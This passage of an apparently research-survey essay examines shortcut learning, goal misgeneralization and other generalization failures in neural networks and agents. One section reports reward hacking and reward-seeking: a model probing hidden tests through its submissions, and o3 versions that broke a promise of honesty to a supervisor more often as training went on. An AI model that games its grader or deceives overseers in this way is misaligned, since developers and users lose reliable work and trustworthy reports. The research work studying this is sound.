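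If a few exceptions can prevent goal misgeneralization, the practical difficulty is finding them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied how rare they can be before ordinary training fails. A level is "telling" if the intended and substitute goals require different behavior there.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, the best possible score on every level is 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but 1% of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner scores 1 on 99% of the levels and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it can stop at any policy that averages within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one, which would score close to 0 if the cheese were usually elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that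 distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the training's tolerance, which is 0.02 here. Whether it does happen depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not address.

Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets:

regret = best possible score − policy's score

An adversary picks levels on which the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those to make its worst regret as small as possible. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on telling ones, so the adversary would choose only telling levels. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst regret is 0. Any policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level the adversary can choose,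 so its average regret stays within 0.02 however the mixture of those levels changes.

Real training methods only approximate this. With ordinary random training, the mouse needed about 10% telling levels in two tasks and 1% in another, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% telling levels. The best method, which could edit levels and used the exact best possible score for each one, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

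Researchers usually can't calculate the best possible score outside such small mazes. In a game with keys and chests, the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's past scores, and it did worse than random training. The agent had rarely done well on the informative levels, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

The proof also assumes that the reward is correct on the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut. This holds for the mouse rewarded for getting cheese, but not for the program that paused Tetris.

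### Why the paused game isn't a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues count the paused game as exploiting a shortcut in the reward, but their own taxonomy doesn't seem to allow it:

1. A shortcut is a learned rule that works in training and on an i.i.d. test, but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would succeed.
2. By the reward as written, pausing works in training, because a paused game is never lost.
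3. It also works under changed conditions. The pieces can fall faster or come in a different order, and as long as the pause button works, there is no failure.
4. By the designer's real aim, pausing already fails in training, and no change of distribution is needed to expose it.
5. On neither standard does the rule first work and then fail, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense of the taxonomy.

It would be a mistake to count pausing as a success in training because it earns reward, and then as a failure afterwards because nobody wanted it. These are different standards, so the table lists them separately.

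| Behavior | Reward in training | Reward after conditions change | What the designer wanted, in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running right in CoinRun | High | Low | Achieved |
| Pausing in Tetris | High | High | Not achieved |

Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

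The two failures also respond differently to changes in training. Moving the coin stops running right from earning the reward, but pausing Tetris is still rewarded however varied the games are. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because if pausing earns the best possible score, its regret is zero on every level and the adversary has no high-regret levels to select.

A preference for easy features also explains little of this behavior. An ideal learner without that preference would pause too, because pausing is optimal under this reward. Hermann and colleagues define the preference by comparing a learner's reliance on a feature with an optimal learner's, so the bias here would be zero. Ease affects at most how soon a learner discovers the trick.

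OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made another case famous, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Newer systems do more elaborate versions of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

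### The best case for a wider definition

One could still argue that both failures are of the same kind, because each agent satisfied a proxy for what its designers meant. One agent's proxy for getting the coin was reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other's proxy for playing well was never losing.

More precisely, a designer chooses a reward with ordinary games in mind, where surviving for a long time goes with playing well. A game paused forever is outside the range the designer considered. On this view, the distribution did change, and the program's search for reward caused the change, much as the tree-chopping agent's success changed its world.

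The reply is convincing when the reward comes from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences. Such a model might come to favor longer answers because people usually chose them. It would do well on new choices of the same kind, then fail on the bloated answers that another model produces to raise its score. This case has every element of the taxonomy. But only the reward model has learned a shortcut, since the model that writes the answers is maximizing the score it receives.

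In the Tetris case, a person chose a poor measure of success. No network learned that proxy, and theories about gradients and simple features can't explain a person's choice. If "shortcut learning" covered this case, it would also cover every other case in which someone optimizes a measure until it stops tracking its purpose, such as a school raising its exam results by drilling old exam papers. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Such a broad category may be useful as a warning, but its cases would share only a description. It would drop the claim that easier features displaced the intended ones, which is most of what made the hypothesis testable.

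### Models that aim at the grader

A program can exploit its reward without knowing that the reward exists, so *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on it. The spinning boat hacked its reward with no such reasoning. A language model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers cheating on a programming test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and then solves the problem properly.

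That honest-looking solution is the difficult case, because from the outside it is identical to the work of a model that wanted to do the task. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Take two copies of the same model.
2. Fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty.
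3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model responds, so the copies can't just imitate an example. The two parties also want opposing things, because when documents in early trials mentioned one party at a time, models tended to assume that everyone else agreed with it. One model, deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. With two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three such test models had learned to please.

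The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but keeping the promise made the task harder to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke it when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
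|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by nearly 70 in the later one. The later version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had read any documents. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, as if the model had already assumed this, while those about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more likely to keep the promise.

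The same trend appeared with morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or company leaders, though the trend varied from test to test. Their preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the documents hadn't just become more persuasive in general.

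The o3 result may not reflect a general effect of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. The replication was a course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that other models behave the same way.

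Reward-seeking is a better candidate for a shortcut, by the outcome definition, than pausing Tetris. Doing what the grader rewards and doing what the developers intend lead to the same behavior wherever the grader is accurate, but to different behavior when it is wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to CoinRun and to the pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals.

In both experiments, however, the unwanted rule depended on a skill the model had gained, so the timing differs from the usual account of easy features. In the theory of LaBonte and Muthukumar, a network learns the simple shortcut first and the harder rule later, if at all. But o3 became more sensitive to the grader as training went on. Working out what an unseen grader rewards takes some sophistication, and Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to discover the strategy more readily. The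 needless searches also appeared only for a tool the model had learned to use.

### Why variety can cure one problem and feed another

Varying the coin's position largely removed the error in CoinRun, but more varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

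Training in more varied environments can favor a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over its training environments. With one environment, a local trick and the general strategy can each earn reward up to 10,000 times. With 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward at most 100 times, while the general strategy can still earn it 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if the model rarely reasons about reward at first, enough variety lets that reasoning dominate by the end of training. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

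The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. "Run right" reliably earns the reward only in levels with the coin at the end, whereas "get the coin" earns it wherever the coin is. Adding levels with moved coins therefore favors the broader strategy, which in this case is the one the designers wanted. A language model trained on thousands of tasks with different graders can adopt either of two broad strategies, doing what the developers intend or doing what the grader rewards. Adding tasks can't stop the second strategy from earning reward, because the grader determines the reward. If a grader makes a mistake, a model that does what the grader rewards earns more than one that does what the developers intend.

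So one account can explain why variety would have opposite effects. Variety weakens a substitute goal if some of the added situations make that goal lose reward, but not if the goal always earns reward. This also fits the robot experiments, where each of the ten camera positions was paired with one task, so following the camera was never a mistake. No amount of variety would stop an agent from pausing Tetris, for the same reason that it would not stop a model from pleasing the grader.

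The account has been tested less on reward-seeking than on substitute goals like "run right". Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of o3, which differ in how much training they had, but didn't vary the number of tasks or graders while keeping the amount of training fixed. The kind of variety also differs between the two cases. CoinRun's designers moved one object in one game with one reward, whereas a language model's developers add whole new tasks.

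It also differs in kind from the explanation Geirhos and colleagues proposed. It concerns which strategies continue to earn reward, whether or not they were intended. How easy a feature is to learn matters only by affecting how likely the model is to try a strategy in the first place. That may be decisive in CoinRun, where both strategies earned full reward until the coin moved, so something other than reward had to lead the model to favor running right. It hardly matters in the paused game, because the reward favored pausing from the start.

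## Failures that no shortcut feature explains

A badly chosen reward explains the paused Tetris game, but networks also fail when the reward or the labels are correct and they have not learned an easier feature in place of the intended one. These failures are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that shortcut learning explains failures across the field, because removing every misleading feature from the training data would not remove their causes.

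### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turned image classification into a game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is right. It loses one point for each wrong guess and must guess again for the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses right or reaches the limit of 20 steps.

Researchers trained an agent to label pictures, using 10,000 training pictures and a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the highest. On the training pictures, the best policy is right the first time, so it never needs a second try. On new pictures, the agent sometimes guessed wrong and then repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended.

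Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses 20 points on each of the other pictures, an average of 2 points per picture overall. An agent that never repeated a wrong guess would lose at most 9 points on a picture, because only nine labels are wrong, so its average loss would be at most 0.9 points.

| What the agent does after a wrong first guess | Points lost on that picture | Average over all pictures |
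|---|---|---|
| Repeats the guess | 20 | 2.0 |
| Eliminates labels, in the worst possible order | 9 | 0.9 |
| Picks any of the ten labels at random each time | about 8.8 | about 0.88 |
| Eliminates labels in random order | 5 on average | 0.5 |

All of these policies score equally well on pictures where the first guess is right, so the training reward doesn't distinguish between them. The agent had a record of every possible guess for every training picture, so inexperience with wrong guesses doesn't explain the repetition either.

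The agent had no memory of its earlier guesses, but it could still have done better by randomizing its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in a game with no step limit, the best policy without memory picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's chance of being right. If one label has a 90% chance and another has 10%, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should pick the first label 75% of the time and would make 0.6 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always picked the first label would never finish on 10% of the pictures.

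The general theory behind this uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which part of the situation is hidden from the agent. Here, the picture determines the label, but the agent can't tell which way of labeling new pictures is correct because many agree with the limited training data. Ghosh and colleagues treat each test episode as if someone drew one of these possibilities at random without telling the agent which. They call this imagined task the epistemic POMDP and show that a policy's average score in it equals its expected score on new cases, provided the agent's initial beliefs are well chosen.

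Under such uncertainty, the action with the highest expected reward may not be the best one in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. One action earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. Either risky action averages −0.5 points, so waiting is best, although an agent that knew its environment would never wait. Standard training optimizes the policy as if the environment were known, so it gives the agent no incentive to learn to wait.

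In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have worked better. The robot fails because it relies on the more informative feature, which is almost the reverse of a shortcut.

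Their remedy trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, it beat a standard method on three of four video games and matched it on the fourth. On the maze game, training four policies without the penalty helped less. With only 50 training levels of that game, the standard agent did worse on new levels after training than the random policy it started from, and the remedy prevented this.

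"Always give your best guess" is an easy rule that worked in training but fails on new clothing pictures from the same distribution. Because it fails this i.i.d. test, the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues doesn't count it as a shortcut, though a defender of the shortcut hypothesis might. A more reasonable defense separates the first mistake from its repetition. The agent may have misread the picture because of a shortcut, while its uncertainty explains why it lost 20 points instead of about 5. But this defense gives up part of the claim about reinforcement learning, since an agent with no shortcuts would still misread some new pictures and repeat its mistakes.

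### Signals that fade

A network can also fail because an unfamiliar input barely affects its output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become stranger, outputs drift toward the best answer a network could give without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution and define it as

f* = the constant f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

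where L is the loss and the sum covers the N training labels yᵢ. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each class 10%. For a network trained with squared error, f* is the average of the training answers.

They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure how much the new inputs differed from the training inputs, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It scores 0.5 if it can't and 1 if it always can. The higher the score, the closer the tested networks' outputs tended to be to the constant. This held for several loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

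Under the proposed mechanism, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input produces activity that lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. If each layer passed on 70% of the usual signal (an invented figure), about 6% would remain after eight layers. Once the signal is weak, the output depends mostly on the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the combined effect of the biases was close to the optimal constant.

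A network that drifts toward the constant can still be correct, because the right class may still score slightly higher than the others. The drift can even be useful when the network is allowed to abstain. Suppose it predicts the reward for each possible action, where naming the right class earns 1, naming a wrong one earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, the constant for each class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts toward it will abstain. Networks trained this way abstained more as inputs became stranger. Ordinary classifiers almost never did, since abstaining was never the right answer in their training.

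The trend also has exceptions. Adversarial examples moved a digit classifier's outputs away from the constant and strengthened its internal signal. This would be expected if attacks work by activating features, whether fragile patterns or the overlapping features that superposition produces. In networks that estimate age from faces, blur moved the outputs toward the constant, but speckled noise raised the age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

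Shortcut learning and signal loss should cause different kinds of errors. A misleading cue pushes the answer in a particular direction, whereas a fading signal lets it drift toward the average. A signal may also fade because a shortcut is missing. A network that relies on grass has less evidence for "cow" on a beach, so its output could drift toward the average too if nothing in the picture suggests another animal. That explanation doesn't extend to heavy noise, which obscures the intended features along with the easy ones. When nothing in the picture is readable, the intended rule would fail too, so the failure doesn't meet the outcome definition of a shortcut.

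### Blind guesses in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in language models' hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data pair a question about an obscure person with a detailed answer. A model that knows nothing about that person can't connect the question to the facts, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It will then invent similar details about other obscure people.

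They tested this by changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one multiple-choice experiment, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model increasingly divided its answers between B and C. In a trivia experiment, they labeled unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. They trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its answers did not depend on familiarity.

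Reinforcement learning gave matching results. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing scored better on average, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when abstaining lost no points.

The term "shortcut learning" does not describe this well. The test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, and an ideal learner with the same gaps in knowledge would guess the same way, so the model has no shortcut bias as Hermann and colleagues define it.

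However, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) traces some hallucinations to shortcut-like associations in the training text rather than to blind guessing. A model might, for instance, infer someone's nationality from a surname that is common in one country. These errors are confident and consistent, they persist in larger models, and detectors that look for signs of uncertainty tend to miss them. Hallucination therefore seems to have at least two causes, blind guessing and shortcuts.

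### Identical training, different rules

Networks with the same architecture and training data often prefer different rules, although the theories that use easy features to explain such preferences suggest they should prefer the same one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different rules that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. The rule engineers get then depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a run's random details, including its initial weights and the order of its examples.

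Structural failure differs from underspecification in that the best rule for the i.i.d. test has to use a misleading feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and the marks can carry information that the rest of the image lacks. The best classifier for such images uses the marks, so all training runs should have the same defect. If the failure comes from underspecification, the runs should differ.

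Their simulated epidemic shows that underspecification doesn't require features. The model has two unknowns, the infection rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. By the standard formula for this model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. The starting point of the fitting procedure determines which forecast it produces.

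D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
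| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

On pixelated pictures, the spread in scores between runs was more than twenty times as large as on ImageNet, and a network's ImageNet score barely predicted its score on the altered pictures. This is good evidence that the seed affects which rule a network learns. But the seed doesn't explain why accuracy is so low. All 50 networks did almost equally badly on ObjectNet, so most of that failure must come from something they share.

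*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives a more striking example from language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The table gives their scores on three kinds of HANS pairs for which word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

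| First sentence → false conclusion | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

BERT scored 0% on swaps of subject and object in the original HANS study, but other runs of the same training might by chance have scored anywhere up to 66%. The 0% is therefore weaker evidence about BERT in general than it seems. Chance made almost no difference on the passive sentences in the last row, where every run failed.

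A defender of the shortcut explanation can point out that chance seems to have determined whether a run learned a shortcut or the intended rule. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that failed on word-overlap pairs came close to ignoring word order, while the more successful ones used grammatical features. D'Amour and colleagues also found that runs can differ in how strongly they rely on a shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT to judge how similar two sentences are and measured how closely its associations between gender and professions followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning.

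Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, did the same kind of study with agents by revisiting the maze experiment in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents.

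Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the choice was between the gem and a green line, many chose the line, while others trained in exactly the same way chose the gem. The explanation seems to be how agents receive color. They receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses only the green grid, it can't see a red line on a black background, so its choice of the yellow gem looks like a preference for color over shape.

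To check this, they tested 100 agents on a red line against a green line, on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, and their preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the remaining variation is unexplained. There were also rare outliers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

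Chance and the theory of easy features may both help explain these results. Red and green predicted the goal equally well and were about equally easy to detect on a black background, so the theory would predict an even split. Preferences were more lopsided on textured backgrounds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that this was because the textures were uneven across the three colors. A feature's availability might therefore set the odds that agents learn to rely on it, while the seed determines which rule a particular agent learns. If so, a single training run is weak evidence for or against the theory, and researchers need many runs to measure the odds.

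Newer studies have found mixed results on how much the seed matters. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six runs of a speech-recognition model. Their error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error rate on the familiar kind of recording had the highest on Common Voice.

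Pretraining looks more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training across 50 runs of small language models, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much the next-word predictions of different runs disagree. The predictions first converge and then diverge. In larger models they slowly converge again, but in the smallest they never do. But as the BERT runs show, models that agree on ordinary text can still disagree OOD.

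### Rules a network can't yet represent

A network may also fail because it can't represent the intended rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds for each network size. They wrote the answers in reverse order and marked each digit's position, two changes that earlier researchers had found necessary for transformers to handle longer sums.

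Transformers with a single layer added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, no matter how wide they were. With three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded while others still failed, and few were in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually as the networks grew. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a network needs a minimum capacity to learn a rule, and that whether a run learns it above that minimum is partly a matter of luck.

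By the outcome definition, the single-layer networks learned a shortcut. But the usual explanation, that an easier feature displaced the intended one, doesn't apply because these networks couldn't learn the intended rule. Adding layers helped, but making other features less predictive wouldn't have. The shortcut explanation is plausible for the larger networks, because some runs learned the general rule while others, trained on the same data, learned one that works only on shorter sums.

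Luck also matters when a network must recombine familiar parts. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Adam Liška and others trained 5,000 recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time, to apply lookup tables one after another. Most failed on new combinations of tables, but a few succeeded. The networks were therefore able to implement the rule, although training seldom produced it.

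Larger models can be more reliable. Zhao and colleagues erased the last attention layer and the output layer of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, then retrained each version 80 times on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. The version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the question format in every run, while the version with 0.5 billion learned it in some runs and scored close to zero in the others. The smaller version also learned it every time when questions made up more than 20% of the data. These networks are tiny by current standards, so they illustrate a cause of failure, not a weakness in today's best models.

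The reversal curse has a different cause. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required going from B to A. A model could learn that a person composed a particular piece of music and still be unable to name the composer when given the title. Training had rewarded it only for producing the title after the name.

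The title identifies the composer, so no cue is misleading, but the model never learned to get from one to the other. A defender of the shortcut explanation could say that the model learned the order of the words instead of the fact, because word order is an easier rule that fits the training text. That is fair, but it doesn't identify a feature that stopped being reliable at test time. Models could already reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, and the most direct remedy is to supply text that states the fact in both directions.

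### Accuracy on the line

As a last counterexample, John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that on many image datasets, networks with higher i.i.d. accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the points often lie close to a line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". If better i.i.d. scores came largely from shortcuts, these networks should tend to do worse OOD, as the pneumonia networks did when researchers made the hospital more predictive. Researchers often take accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

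Accuracy may drop simply because the new test is harder for every network. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how easily a model confuses it with other classes. Out-of-distribution datasets contained more of these easily confused images, which accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. The paper partly attributes the confusion to spurious correlations, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, so difficulty and shortcuts aren't necessarily rival explanations.

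Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide failures caused by shortcuts. In an invented example, 80% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) test cases are ordinary and 20% belong to a subgroup where a shortcut misleads the model.

| Network | i.i.d. accuracy | Ordinary OOD cases | Subgroup | OOD average |
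|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 30% | 74% |

Network B does better on the i.i.d. test and on the OOD average, so the two networks fit the line. But it does much worse on the subgroup.

Salaudeen and colleagues built a search method, OODSelect, to find subsets of real test sets on which networks with higher i.i.d. accuracy tend to do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the OOD test set. Jarvis's MIT article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of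 the data in a new setting.

A search like this will always find something, because in any large test set the better networks will do worse on some examples by chance. So it matters that the researchers describe the subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that the examples recognizably belong together, and that they exclude images that are simply hard to classify. But a reversed trend doesn't show which feature caused the errors. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write only that the overall correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, while another version of the abstract has "often".

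Even without subgroups, the line is also weaker evidence against shortcuts than it appears. It only shows differences between networks, and a shortcut that all of them used to the same degree would lower every OOD score without changing their order. This may have happened with the 50 ResNets, which all scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, or they may all have had difficulty recognizing objects from unusual views, with no shortcut involved. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a correlation between two test scores. They would have to change the suspected feature, as in the pneumonia study.

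## What the account must predict, and how its predictions have fared

The pneumonia researchers could show why one network failed because they changed the feature they suspected. A unifying explanation must also let researchers predict, given a new dataset and a new kind of network, which feature the network will rely on and what will go wrong when that feature stops being reliable. It therefore makes at least five predictions.

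| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A measure of ease taken before training identifies the feature a network will use | Of two equally predictive features, networks mostly use the one that measured as harder |
| Errors follow the shortcut, so the network gives the answer the shortcut indicates | Wrong answers are scattered, or stay the same whatever the shortcut indicates |
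| The harder the core feature is relative to the shortcut, the more exceptions it takes to end the reliance | The number of exceptions needed has nothing to do with ease |
| If the core feature is the easier one, the network learns it even when the shortcut fits all the training data | Networks adopt the harder shortcut anyway |
| Ease and reliance are related in the same way in images, text and agents | A curve fitted in one domain fails in the others |

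A theory that worked only for image classifiers could correctly predict every row except the last. If the prediction in that row held, ease of learning would be a rule shared across fields and not just a good account of one.

The measure has to be taken before training because a trained network is a poor guide to what was easy for it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that networks suppress features they don't use for classification, sometimes including features that predict the label perfectly, so a feature that is hard to extract after training may once have been easy. In the text experiments in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), one kind of spurious feature stayed easy to extract from trained networks even when it had no relation to the label, which suggests that a network may not be using a feature just because it is easy to extract.

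### Ease and evidence in language models

Researchers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representation of a sentence with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) started by asking why BERT still relied on word overlap in the HANS test.

Their answer combines two quantities. Extractability is how easily a pretrained model can learn to detect a feature. Evidence is the share of fine-tuning examples that are exceptions, meaning that the shortcut appears without the core feature.

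They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the same 1,000 sentences, and the sender has to transmit which of them contain a certain feature. Without any help this costs one bit per sentence. But both can train a copy of the model on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next one, and a label that the model predicted with probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. A label predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.0145 bits. The total is the feature's description length:

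MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ, summed over the labels

With invented numbers, suppose the model needs 100 sentences to pick up the shortcut and 800 to pick up the core feature. The shortcut costs about 100 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 113 bits and the core feature about 800 + 200 × 0.0145 ≈ 803. The core feature's relative extractability is

MDL(shortcut) / MDL(core) = 113 / 803 ≈ 0.14

A value below 1 means the shortcut is easier, and a value above 1 means the core feature is easier.

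Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In each, the core feature was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a property that tended to accompany grammatical sentences, such as greater length or a particular opening word. They fine-tuned five models on sets of about 2,000 sentences, varied the share of exceptions to the shortcut from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which each model became almost perfect.

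The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions a model needed before it used the core feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. It was −0.58 for a simpler network without this kind of pretraining. But that network could learn the core feature in isolation on only 11 of the 20 datasets, so many of its failures may have come from not learning the grammar at all. When the core feature was clearly the easier one, models used it even when the data contained no exceptions, so nothing in training penalized the shortcut. This is the best evidence so far that the account can predict success as well as failure.

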